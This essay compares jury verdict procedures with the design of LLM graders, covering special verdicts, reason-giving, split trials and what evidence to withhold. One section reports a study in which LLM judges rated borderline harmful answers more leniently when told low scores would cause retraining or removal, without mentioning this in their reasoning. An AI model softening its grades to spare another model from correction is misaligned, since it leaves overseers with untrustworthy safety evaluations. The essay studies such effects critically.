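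Some of this large contrast may come from the voting rules, which differed between the two kinds of jury. A general verdict had to be unanimous within 30 minutes, while a majority could settle each question on the special form. Majority voting can turn a modest lead among jurors into a very large one among juries. Across both groups, 46% of jurors initially favoured the employer, 32% favoured the maid and the rest were unsure, so majority votes would probably have favoured him fairly often even without the questions.

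The main test excluded the eight deadlocked juries. If a majority had been enough for a verdict, those juries might have gone either way, and the share of general-verdict juries finding liability could have been anywhere from 23% to 59%. With them excluded, the odds of liability with a special verdict were 0.15 times those with a general verdict, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.13, which includes no effect. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that special verdicts make a finding of liability less likely.

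Jurors who used the special form expressed more confidence in their group's verdict. That may be partly because every special-verdict jury reached a result, whereas more than a third of the other juries did not. Evidence from real trials is mixed. In a 1994 field study described in *Diverging Decisions*, jurors who used a form the researchers called a special verdict were more likely to feel that they had decided correctly. According to Greene and Bornstein, special verdicts are generally popular with the judges who have tried them, and less so with jurors. Satisfaction is a poor guide, though, because jurors seldom notice what has influenced them.

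### Criminal cases and the defendant's religion

Nepveu sums up earlier research as showing that juries are good at facts and bad at law. In several studies, jurors recalled about 75% of case facts correctly but only about half of the judge's instructions. Deliberation tended to correct mistakes about the facts but reinforce mistakes about the instructions. A form that asks jurors for facts and leaves the law to the judge should therefore help, because it uses their strengths. But questions on verdict forms often contain some law, such as "malice" or "reckless disregard" in the maid's case.

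Avani Mehta Sood's *Verdict Format on Trial* (Vanderbilt Law Review, 2026) tested criminal verdict forms. Mock jurors either gave a general verdict or answered a series of questions and then decided guilt. Because the same person answered the questions and decided guilt, the study is a better test of whether answering questions first changes the verdict.

*Diverging Decisions* reports that in a first experiment, answering the questions did not help jurors understand the law, but jurors who answered them acquitted the defendant more often. The questions may have led jurors to think carefully about the elements of the crime, or may have given them more chances to find a reason for doubt without improving their understanding of the law.

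The second experiment involved a mercy killing, where sympathy might lead jurors to be lenient. When the defendant was a white or Black Christian, but not when he was a Muslim, jurors were more likely to convict him of a lesser crime if they gave a general verdict than if they answered the questions. Convicting him of a lesser crime can be merciful if the alternative is a murder conviction, but harsh if the alternative is acquittal. Burd and colleagues think Sood's two experiments suggest that the questions may make jurors more lenient, but only toward some defendants.

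On that reading, the questions could widen the gap between defendants who committed the same act. Sood's results therefore give some reason to doubt that a structured form will treat everyone more equally. A developer could run into the same problem if asking a grader for factual findings first made it stricter about errors in curt replies but not in warm ones. An average over all replies would hide the difference.

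### Reasons written before a decision

The strongest evidence for changing the order comes from Liu's (2018) experiments on serving judges in China, reported in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* Some received material designed to create negative feelings towards the defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than judges who went straight to the decision.

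A second experiment suggests that writing a list of findings may not have been essential, because making judges spend time deliberating had a similar effect. The benefit could have come from slowing down or from thinking about the case for longer.

In a third experiment, Liu had judges delegate the writing of reasons, as some judges do with law clerks, and this strengthened the bias. Developers sometimes use one model to pick an answer and another to explain the choice. If Liu's result carries over, using a second model this way would not correct the choice and might make it worse, although a model doesn't have a judge's reasons for feeling less responsible.

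Writing reasons first made little difference in the maid's case, unlike in Liu, but jurors there reported little emotion of any kind. Their fear averaged 1.3 on a scale that started at 1, and their emotions did not predict their verdicts. Liu's participants were also trained judges, and their cases involved theft and corruption. Both results make sense if writing reasons first helps only when emotion would otherwise distort the decision.

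Giving reasons can also change which standard people apply. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) studied cases in which following the formal rule might conflict with a just result. Katz reports on a research page, *judicial decision making*, that judges who gave written reasons kept closer to legal norms and relied less on ideas of fairness. They may not have understood the facts any better. The shift would be welcome in a grader that should follow a rubric, but it is what the First Circuit in *Spock* feared written questions could cause.

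### Telling jurors the questions before the evidence

Judges can also present the questions much earlier. Civil jurors usually hear the law only at the end, after they have formed a view of the case. A judge who explains the law at the start gives them a framework for sorting the evidence as it arrives.

Greene and Bornstein describe a 1993 experiment by ForsterLee and colleagues in which several plaintiffs sued over injuries of differing severity from exposure to a toxic substance. Mock jurors who heard the rules on compensation before the evidence gave the most money to the worst-injured plaintiff and the least to the least-injured one. Those who heard them afterwards did not distinguish between the plaintiffs. This is one of the few results here that bear directly on the quality of the judgments, because compensation is supposed to rise with the severity of the injury.

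A related experiment in 1995 was harder to interpret. The evidence favoured the plaintiffs, and jurors who received early instructions gave higher awards. They may have understood the evidence better or looked for the kind of evidence the judge had described.

In a field experiment in Wisconsin, Heuer and Penrod assigned judges in 34 civil trials to give or withhold early instructions. The instructions did not improve jurors' memory of the evidence or reduce their confusion, but they helped jurors follow legal guidelines. An LLM judge's prompt can likewise put the questions before or after the reply. Putting them first is easy, but a model that can look back at the whole prompt does not have quite the same difficulty as jurors, who must apply a rule to evidence they heard days earlier.

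### Trials heard in phases

Split trials produce larger effects, but besides changing the order, they keep the evidence about damages out of the first phase.

Greene and Bornstein report that in a 1963 study of injury cases in the federal courts of northern Illinois, defendants won 79% of split trials and 42% of ordinary ones. These were real trials, so the cases that went to a split trial may have differed from the rest. Horowitz and Bordens (1990) avoided that problem by showing mock juries the same toxic-injury case in different formats. Most juries that heard everything at once found for the plaintiffs, and most juries in split trials found for the defendant. The juries that heard everything used evidence about damages to support their decisions on other questions.

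The juries in split trials also gave higher average awards when they found for the plaintiffs. A defendant in a split trial might therefore lose less often but pay more after losing, so the win rate alone can't show which format is better for either side.

Hearing about a severe injury might make jurors see the defendant as more to blame, or it might make them accept weaker proof of liability so that they can help someone in need. Bornstein's research on injury severity supports the second explanation. When his mock jurors could not award damages, the severity of the injury had almost no effect on their decisions about liability, even though they still knew how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

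Courts can also separate compensation from punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Two experiments tested this.

| Effect of splitting the trial | Landsman and colleagues (1998) | Greene, Woody and Winter (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for compensation | Less likely | Not tested, because jurors learned that the defendant was liable |
| Amount of compensation | Lower when the plaintiff's case was moderately strong | No difference |
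| Amount of punitive damages | Higher | Higher |

The increase in punitive damages surprised the researchers. In the first study, only juries that had already sided with the plaintiff reached the second phase, and this selection would raise the average award. That can't explain the second study, where all the jurors considered punitive damages. Greene and Bornstein suggest instead that evidence of the defendant's wealth and bad conduct affects jurors more when they hear it just before deciding. Holding that evidence back protects the first decision but may give the evidence too much influence over the second.

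### The case for keeping the story whole

According to Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, a leading theory of how jurors decide, jurors listen to the evidence and arrange it as they go into a narrative of what happened and why. They then compare that narrative with the possible verdicts and choose the one that fits it best. Special verdicts are based on the assumption that a trial divides neatly into questions, but if the model is right, jurors don't think that way.

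In the broken-stair case, a juror might picture a landlord who reads the tenant's emails, puts off the repair to save money, and hears about the fall a week later. In this account, the emails, the repair budget and the date of the accident support one another. A juror who fills in a form with a separate question about each could miss those connections. The juror might then doubt that the landlord read a particular email, even though the landlord's later behaviour makes little sense otherwise.

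*Diverging Decisions* describes experiments from 1992 that support this worry. Mock jurors' decisions matched the evidence better when it came in chronological order than when the researchers grouped it by legal issue. Jurors who received the evidence item by item also did worse and were less confident than those who received it as a story.

These experiments changed how jurors received the evidence, whereas jurors usually answer the questions in a special verdict after hearing all of it. By then they may already have built their story and can use it to answer each question. The objection is therefore stronger against dividing up the evidence than against asking separate questions about it.

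Stories also cause errors. In other work by Pennington and Hastie, mock jurors sometimes remembered evidence that nobody had presented because it fitted their account of the case. The same habit does harm in coherence-based reasoning, where people's views of the facts and their conclusion shift to fit each other. An attractive compromise is to let a fact-finder see the whole sequence of events and then answer each question by citing specific evidence. Spain's juries and the special-verdict juries in the maid's case did roughly that, but nobody has compared their answers with a known correct answer.

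### Model graders that take one criterion at a time

Developers face a similar choice with rubrics. They can ask an LLM judge to assess all the criteria in one request, or send each criterion in a separate request. The second method resembles a special verdict taken one question at a time, except that the judge does not have access to its earlier answers.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran both methods in September 2026 with three fast, lower-priced LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The material came from seven public benchmarks with human ratings, covering chemistry answers, health advice, essays, dialogues and general questions. The judges considered 5,003 reply-criterion pairs, and each criterion had the same wording under both methods.

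Rao and Callison-Burch mainly aimed to compare the LLM judges with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They made 27 accuracy comparisons between each decision model and the judges. When the judges assessed one criterion at a time, they were significantly more accurate than Jev in four comparisons and than the Decider in five. With either method, neither count exceeded six.

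The LLM judges did not clearly outperform the decision models when the criteria were separated, as they should have if separation had made them much more accurate. The researchers conclude that the choice of method changed none of their main findings. Smaller gains are still possible, because many comparisons were inconclusive.

Some errors survived the separation. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, the three judges matched the human rating between 39% and 55% of the time when they scored one criterion at a time. A baseline that always gave the same answer matched it 60% of the time. The judges also agreed with one another much more than with the human raters. They may have misinterpreted the criteria in the same way, or the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. Sending the criteria separately fixes neither problem. Separate requests did weaken the halo effect in Sunkavalli's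 audit, but scores that influence one another less are not necessarily more accurate.

Two features of the September test limit what it can show about facts and values. Even the judges that saw the whole rubric had to give a verdict on every criterion, so the test did not include a single overall grade, which would have been the closest match to a general verdict. Every request also showed the judge the complete reply, including its tone and layout.

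### Reasoning before or after the score

Order affects a language model mechanically, in a way it does not affect people, because the model writes its output piece by piece and each piece can depend only on what came before. If an LLM judge writes "Reply A" and then explains why, the explanation cannot have influenced the choice, whereas findings written before the choice can influence it.

Many current models also reason privately before they write anything. Such a model may settle on Reply A during that hidden stage and then write findings that only justify the choice. Putting the findings first in the visible output therefore does not guarantee that the model reached them before its verdict.

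Rao and Callison-Burch provide some indirect evidence on how much prior reasoning helps. They repeated the one-criterion test with the LLM judges set to high reasoning effort, and this did not change their main conclusions either. The decision models write out no reasoning but performed about as well as the LLM judges. Jev was significantly more accurate than an LLM judge in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four, and the Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five. So written reasoning isn't necessary for accuracy at this level. However, the decision models were also trained differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

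When the same decision-maker finds the facts and gives the verdict, changing the order of the steps does not reliably help on its own. It helped Liu's judges when they had a feeling to resist. Writing reasons first made little difference to the jurors in the maid's case, and Sood's questions changed jurors' verdicts without improving their understanding of the law. The biggest shifts came when researchers also took the final decision away from jurors or withheld some of the evidence from them.

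A developer could test the effect of order directly by having the same grader judge the same pairs of replies, each with a known factual error, in three ways. The grader would choose and then list its findings in the first, and list its findings and then choose in the second. In the third, it would reason freely for about the same length before choosing, as the equivalent of Liu's forced deliberation. If the second and third do equally well, the benefit comes from extra reasoning, and listing the findings doesn't improve accuracy, although the list would still let people see where the grader went wrong.

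## What a fact-finder must see and what should be withheld

Split trials change verdicts more than reordering the questions does, probably because they also keep some evidence from the jurors. But a fact-finder who sees too little also makes mistakes. American courts have argued for more than a century about what to keep from juries, and recent experiments on LLM judges have tested both what misleads a grader and what information it needs.

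### Evidence that jurors can't ignore

In the broken-stair case, the jury would usually not learn that the landlord has liability insurance, offered to settle, or repaired the stair the day after the fall. *Blindfolding the Jury* (Diamond, Casper and Ostergren, 1989) lists these among many facts that American courts keep from jurors. In criminal trials, courts generally don't let jurors see a defendant's criminal record if the defendant does not testify.

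Some of this information is relevant. A man with three burglary convictions may well be more likely than a stranger to have committed a fourth burglary. Courts exclude his record because they expect jurors to give it too much weight. They exclude other evidence to avoid discouraging useful behaviour. For example, a landlord may leave a broken stair unrepaired if he thinks a jury will treat the repair as an admission of fault.

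Letting jurors hear information and then telling them to ignore it often fails. When defendants testify, many courts let prosecutors mention earlier convictions, and the judge tells jurors to use them only to decide whether to believe the testimony. Mock jurors who hear about a record still convict more often, especially if the earlier crime matches the present charge. Diamond and colleagues cite evidence that the record affects verdicts directly, not only by making jurors doubt the defendant's testimony.

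Jonathan Casper and colleagues found a similar problem in lawsuits over illegal police searches. Jurors were supposed to disregard what the search had turned up, but those who learned that it had uncovered a crime still gave the plaintiff fewer and smaller awards. They also remembered ambiguous testimony, such as how reliable the police informants were, as less favourable to the plaintiff. The forbidden fact had changed how they understood the rest of the case, and jurors seldom notice such influences. Diamond and colleagues conclude that courts should withhold information likely to have this effect.

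### Verdicts without their consequences

Courts also withhold the consequences of a verdict from jurors. In *Shannon v. United States* (1994), a defendant who claimed insanity wanted jurors told that an acquittal on that ground would probably send him to an institution. The Supreme Court refused because juries are not supposed to consider the consequences of their verdicts. *The Informed Jury* (Epps and Ortman, 2022) reports that at least 25 states have standard instructions telling criminal jurors to disregard punishment, and that only two, Louisiana and North Carolina, clearly depart from the rule of keeping jurors ignorant of it.

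Civil courts have a similar rule for special verdicts. *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries* (Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, 1998) traces it to Wisconsin, whose supreme court ruled in 1890 that jurors must not consider how their answers would affect the parties. The rule matters most in states that deny plaintiffs compensation once their share of the blame reaches a fixed limit, because jurors who know the limit can adjust that share to get the result they want.

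Eighteenth-century English juries openly recorded false findings of fact out of mercy. Stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house could mean hanging, so juries often valued the goods at 39. In a 1754 case that Epps and Ortman describe, a man was accused of stealing a watch and cash worth 441 shillings. After the judge told the jury about the 40-shilling threshold, it convicted him of stealing 39 shillings' worth. Sheep-stealing charges were harder to reduce than shoplifting charges because a sheep could not be stolen in part. In Surrey, juries acquitted 52.5% of defendants accused of stealing sheep but only 17.2% of those accused of shoplifting.

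### What jurors guess when nobody tells them

Jurors can think about the consequences of a verdict even when nobody tells them what those are, which undermines an assumption behind the case for secrecy. Diamond and colleagues gave 192 registered voters in Illinois a short description of a car hitting a pedestrian and asked who should pay. 24% brought up insurance, though nobody had mentioned it. At that rate, there is about an 81% chance that at least one member of a six-person jury would think of it. In a separate survey of 286 civil jurors, 54% had believed the defendant was insured, and 15% admitted that their beliefs about insurance had affected the verdict.

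Wrong guesses can do harm. In American antitrust cases, the court automatically triples the damages a jury awards, but only two of the 192 voters showed that they knew this. Jurors who don't know may add to the award to punish the company, and the court then triples that addition too. In capital cases, some juries have interrupted their deliberations to ask whether a murderer could get parole. If the alternative is life without parole and nobody tells the jurors, they may choose death because they fear his release.

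Secrecy also causes trouble when juries assign percentages of blame. In the Illinois survey, 88% of answers were multiples of ten. An uninformed jury may settle on 50% because it's a convenient number, without realising that in some states this leaves the plaintiff with nothing. Wisconsin juries chose 50% often enough that the state raised its limit from 50% to 51%, though it still kept the limit secret from juries.

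Leibman and colleagues ran an experiment in which some juries were told about the limit. Those juries put more of the blame on defendants and so gave plaintiffs money more often, but the awards were smaller, and the total cost to defendants did not change significantly. Knowing the consequences did affect how juries divided the blame, as supporters of secrecy fear. But the experiment can't show which juries were more accurate, because the case had no known correct percentage.

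Diamond and colleagues suggest sometimes telling jurors the rule and explaining its purpose. In their survey, 75% of people who had heard the reasons for tripling damages supported it, compared with 60% of those who had not. Explaining the rule may make jurors less inclined to work around it, although the survey did not measure actual awards.

### The argument for telling jurors the punishment

Epps and Ortman go further and want judges to tell every criminal jury the minimum and maximum sentence for each charge. They think jurors might then demand stronger proof when the sentence is life in prison than when it is a fine, and might acquit a plainly guilty person because the sentence is cruel. They welcome both effects because they think a jury's main task is to authorise punishment, which it can't do properly without knowing what the punishment is. They also expect legislators and prosecutors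 to avoid extreme sentences if these start to make convictions harder to win.

This is mainly an argument about the jury's political role, and a fact checker has no such role because nobody needs its consent to retrain a chatbot. The point about stronger proof is more relevant, since developers may reasonably want more certainty before rejecting a reply about an eviction than one about a film. But the checker can report how likely a claim is to be true, and developers can decide separately how much certainty to require, so the checker doesn't need information about the consequences of its answer.

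### A notice about what the verdict will cause

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether such knowledge changes an LLM judge's verdict. The researchers collected 1,520 responses to prompts from three benchmarks and never altered them. The set included safe responses, refusals, openly harmful responses and borderline ones. One borderline response accurately described the toxic gas that bleach and ammonia produce but gave no safety advice.

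Three LLM judges rated every response as safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. In one condition, the instructions did not mention consequences. In each of the other three, a short notice included one sentence about a consequence of the scores: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The table shows how often the judges rated borderline answers as unsafe on HarmBench, a test built around harmful requests.

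| LLM judge | No notice | Retraining | Removal | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Every notice made every judge more lenient on these answers. DeepSeek-R1-32B had the largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, which means it missed almost a third of the borderline answers it would otherwise have caught. Changes on clear cases were mostly smaller. Some of the leniency helped, because the judges wrongly flagged fewer safe answers on HarmBench in most conditions.

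The pattern is much weaker elsewhere. On HarmBench, 30 of the 36 comparisons moved towards leniency and three towards strictness. On WildGuard, the other safety benchmark, 16 moved towards leniency and 13 towards strictness. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points towards leniency on these two benchmarks, but their detailed results average only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

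It's also unclear whether the judges were responding to the consequences. Gupta and colleagues expected the notice about wide release to make them stricter, since approving a harmful model would then do more damage, but it made them more lenient in most HarmBench comparisons. Any notice headed "important context" might have done the same, and the experiment didn't test this with an irrelevant notice of similar length. DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts were also partly random, so part of the largest drop may be due to chance.

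DeepSeek-R1-32B was the only judge that wrote out its reasoning. A keyword search of that reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 judgments made with a notice, which suggests that people reading the reasoning would not have spotted the influence. However, the search may not have worked properly, because its keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to appear somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

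All three judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seems to be no published replication with newer models. The nearest later study, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), tested advice instead of grading. It gave seven models high-stakes questions in which the same probability appeared as a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The wording changed the type of recommendation in 32.4% of cases, usually by making it more or less certain rather than reversing it. Putting the probabilities into a standard form greatly reduced this effect. These results make it more plausible that framing still affects models, but they don't show that graders protect other models from retraining.

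Even weak evidence is enough to justify not telling a fact checker what will happen to the chatbot it is checking, because the fact checker doesn't need that information. It can read "10 days" on an eviction notice without knowing what will happen to the chatbot that wrote "30 days".

### Labels that name the author

A grader may also know who wrote an answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested whether an authorship label alone affects scores. To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

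Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections, after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one from another model, and showed the judge each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, and the true author made almost no difference.

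Six models raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label.

When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores. Neither task had a correct answer, so the label's effect on factual checks remains unknown. The effect could be smaller there, since a checker that can read the notice needs other clues less. But the label contains no information about the deadline, so a developer loses nothing by removing it.

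### Judges that never see the source

Withholding too much from a judge can do more damage than showing it any of these labels or notices. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) gives the example of a user who asked a chatbot what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot had three reference passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. An LLM judge that saw only this cautious reply approved it all three times. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price per square foot.

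A more intelligent judge would not fully solve this problem. The same reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices, and a judge that can't see the passages has to give the same verdict in both cases. General knowledge may help it guess what a particular document contains, but can't confirm the guess.

Kumar and colleagues tested three LLM judges with and without the source document on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge catches and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but scored far lower without the document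 than Flash did with it.

Poorly informed judges do further harm when another model acts on their criticism. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers after receiving different kinds of feedback, then checked the results without an LLM judge. The table shows the percentage of requirements met or answers correct.

| Feedback before revising | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
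|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| None, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |

In the first task, the "source" was the user's instructions. Feedback from the judge that could not see them caused the model to break 331 requirements it had already met and fix only 90. In a smaller test, each further round of this feedback made the answers worse.

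Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, so the 14-point drop is an extreme case. When the judge saw the user's request but not its detailed requirements, the result still fell by about 8 points. The question-answering test is closer to ordinary use because the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting text. Its feedback in that test did about as much harm as a bare request to revise. Giving Gemini the source produced little or no gain on the last two tasks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 with the source improved the answers on all three.

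The researchers, who work at a company called Hosho, wrote down 83 specific predictions before testing them. They tested 81, of which 32 met the standard set in advance, although 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the numerical predictions they drew from a theory of control systems failed. The basic gap between judges with and without the source held across several datasets, so the failures cast more doubt on the theory than on that result. The researchers kept the predictions in a private record without an outside timestamp, which is weaker evidence than a public registration.

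### Helpful-looking material that misleads

Developers often have a model answer available, but it can mislead a fact-finder even alongside the source. When Kumar and colleagues tested an LLM judge on news summaries, it wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences if it saw only the summary. That fell to 31% when the judge also had the original article, but rose to 70% when it had both the article and a good summary by a human writer. The judge probably treated true statements as errors because the human writer had chosen to include different details.

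A reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer. In the tenant's case, "10 days" is the only correct deadline on the notice, but there are many good ways to explain what to do before it expires. A reference reply could therefore help a checker with the number and still mislead it about the rest of the advice.

Even seeing the user's question can lead a judge to reject correct answers. In one test, a judge without the source wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to think of its own answer and mark down anything different. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so the question may not be the only cause.

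A fact checker may not need every page of a long source. In one test, a judge saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, but made slightly more false accusations. Requiring a citation for every alleged error reduced false accusations with almost no downside.

### Dividing the material in the tenant's case

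An eviction notice is short, so the checker should get all of it. If the answer also depends on a 40-page lease, the developer could supply only the relevant clauses, but an exception on another page might change the deadline. The checker must be able to request more text or return "not enough information".

The fact-finder also needs each claim with any conditions the reply attached to it. It may need the tenant's question to tell which deadline the reply means, but the developer can remove "I'm fairly sure I have 30 days", which could lead the fact-finder to agree with the tenant.

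The later judge needs to know how a wrong deadline would harm the tenant, because that harm helps determine how serious the error is. But neither grader needs to know who wrote the reply or how its score will affect the chatbot, including whether it will lead to retraining.

Show the fact checker:

- the complete notice, and any lease clauses or laws that affect the deadline
- the date and method of delivery, and where the tenant lives
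- each factual claim with its conditions, and a neutral version of the question if the claim is unclear without it
- a definition of a factual error, and an instruction to cite the passage behind each finding

Show only the later judge:

- the fact checker's findings and citations
- the full reply, including its tone, length and layout
- the tenant's original message, including any worries or hopes about the deadline
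- what the tenant could lose by missing the deadline
- the rubric for weighing errors against clarity, completeness and kindness

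## Questions that are partly factual and partly normative

A developer can send facts to one grader and judgments to another only if someone can tell them apart. The tenant's deadline is clearly factual, because "10 days" is printed on the notice. Facts and judgments are harder to separate when the question is whether a reply is misleading, harmful or biased, because each of these questions applies a standard to facts, as questions of negligence and malice do in law.

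Evidence can settle a large part of most mixed questions, but the amount of judgment left over varies a lot.

| Question | What evidence can settle | What judgment remains |
|---|---|---|
| Was the landlord negligent about the stair? | What the landlord knew, how likely a fall was, what a repair would have cost | How much care a reasonable landlord takes |
| Did a newspaper print a false story with malice? | Whether the editor knew it was false or seriously doubted it | Very little, because the law has defined the term |
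| Is a reply misleading? | What readers believe afterwards, whether it is true, and whether it affects what they do | How many misled readers are too many, and which readers matter most |
| Is a reply harmful? | What people might do with it, how likely injuries are and how severe | How much risk is acceptable in return for how much usefulness |
| Is a reply biased? | Whether the answer changes when only a person's race, sex or age changes | Which differences in treatment are unfair |

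### Negligence and malice

The legal news site JD Supra divides the court's analysis in the bankruptcy case *Lakeridge* into three steps. The court chooses a legal test, finds the historical facts, and decides whether those facts satisfy the test. Only the last step is a mixed question. In a negligence case, the test is whether the defendant took reasonable care, which is so general that most of the difficulty is in applying it to the facts.

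In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand tried to make the test more exact. On his formula, a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of an accident without it, and $L$ the loss the accident would cause. Say that repairing the stair costs $200, the chance of a fall is 2%, and a fall would do $40,000 of damage. The expected loss is $800, so the landlord was negligent. All three numbers look like findings of fact. But somebody still had to decide how many dollars a broken hip is worth, and whether a landlord may really leave a stair broken if the repair costs $900.

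A court can go further and turn the standard into a fixed rule. In 1927 Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who can't otherwise tell whether a train is close must stop at the crossing and get out to look. A jury applying that rule only has to decide whether the driver got out. Seven years later the court limited the rule, with Benjamin Cardozo pointing out in its opinion that getting out can be useless or even dangerous, because a train may arrive while the driver is walking back to the car. Solomon returns to this debate in *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice* to challenge the assumption that reasonable care must always be a question for the jury. Holmes's rule made the question factual, but it gave bad answers in situations he hadn't thought of, and a rubric can fail in the same way.

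American libel law leaves less room for moral judgment in deciding whether a publisher acted with malice than in deciding whether it was negligent, even though malice sounds like the more moral accusation. When a public official sues, "actual malice" means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and recklessness means having serious doubts about its truth. An editor who knows a story about the mayor is false meets this definition even if she likes him, but hating him isn't enough if she believes the story. Her state of mind is a matter of fact, though it may be hard to prove. The courts reduced the need for moral judgment by giving "malice" a new meaning, and under this test they don't decide whether the editor acted out of spite.

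### A reply that misleads without a false sentence

Suppose the tenant gets a third answer, Reply C, in which all three sentences are true: "Many eviction notices in your state give tenants 30 days to respond. A tenant who responds in time can contest the eviction. Courts often want to see rent receipts, and collecting them can take two weeks." A fact checker that splits the reply into separate claims will pass every one. But the tenant will probably conclude that the deadline is 30 days away, spend two weeks looking for receipts, and lose the chance to contest the eviction.

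The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners assume a speaker is giving them enough relevant information. So when a tenant asks about their own deadline and the speaker mentions 30 days, the tenant takes that as the answer.

A better factual question for the checker is what a typical tenant would believe about the deadline after reading the reply. A developer could test this by showing Reply C to 100 people and asking them to write down the date by which they would respond. Under its 1983 policy on deceptive advertising, the US Federal Trade Commission similarly considers whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and whether it is important enough to affect their choices.

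If 70 of the 100 people write down the wrong date, nobody will dispute that Reply C is misleading. If only eight do, we can't tell from the survey whether eight is too many. Those eight might have skimmed the reply, or they might read English poorly and be the tenants who most need help. Whether the reply should have been written with them in mind is a normative judgment, and the word "reasonably" in the Commission's test requires the same kind of judgment.

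### Whether law and fact differ in kind

Some legal scholars doubt that courts have ever had a real distinction to apply. Pardo and Allen (2017), in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*, an article first published in 2003, argue that "law" and "fact" are labels for who gets to decide. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. If questions of law and questions of fact differed in kind, they would differ in what they are about, in how people find the answers, or in what the terms mean.
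2. They are not about different sorts of thing. That a state gives tenants 10 days to respond is a fact about the world, just as it is a fact that a stair was broken.
3. People find the answers in similar ways, by gathering evidence and reasoning from it.
4. No definition of the two terms sorts questions the way courts actually sort them.
5. The labels must therefore reflect practical choices about whether the judge or the jury should decide.

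According to Pardo and Allen, those choices depend on the relationship between judge and jury, the conventional meanings of the words, and whether an issue is general or specific to one case.

The history of foreign law supports them. American federal courts treated the content of another country's law as a fact for the parties to prove until a 1966 rule made it a question of law, although foreign law itself had not changed. The British case *Brutus v Cozens* (1973) also supports them. Dennis Brutus had disrupted a Wimbledon tennis match to protest against apartheid, and prosecutors charged him with insulting behaviour. The House of Lords held that "insulting" was an ordinary English word, so its meaning was a question of fact. Smith (2009) explains in *The Analytic Distinction between Questions of Fact and Questions of Law* that Australian courts follow the same approach but treat the meaning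 of a technical legal term as a question of law, so the label depends on which kind of word the legislature used.

The best reply, *Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law*, concedes much of this. It argues that courts fairly consistently call a question factual when answering it requires inductive inference about the events in dispute, which means reasoning from evidence to what probably happened. For example, whether the landlord read the tenant's emails is a factual question, but whether landlords must inspect stairs every week is not.

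Smith has a different objection to such practical accounts, which is that one must already know something about what kind of question it is to say that a judge is better placed than a jury to answer it. Sevelin (2019), in *What about the non-legal facts*, keeps a distinction but draws it between legal and non-legal facts. Nunn (2021), in *Law, Fact, and Procedural Justice*, sides more with Pardo and Allen, and wants courts to choose the decision-maker openly instead of arguing about labels.

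Pardo and Allen's argument, if correct, causes few problems for a developer, because looking up a statute is a factual task for a grader anyway. The developer needs to distinguish what is written in the notice or statute from what would be good for the tenant, and their argument doesn't undermine that distinction. Their conclusion is also useful because it suggests giving each question to whichever grader answers it best, regardless of how the question is labeled.

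### Words that describe and evaluate at once

A more serious challenge comes from moral philosophy. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams drew attention to "thick" concepts such as courage, treachery and brutality, which seem to describe an act and judge it at the same time. Hilary Putnam's main example, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), is "cruel". The argument can be set out like this:

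1. "Cruel" describes. A historian who writes that a king was unusually cruel can be right or wrong about it.
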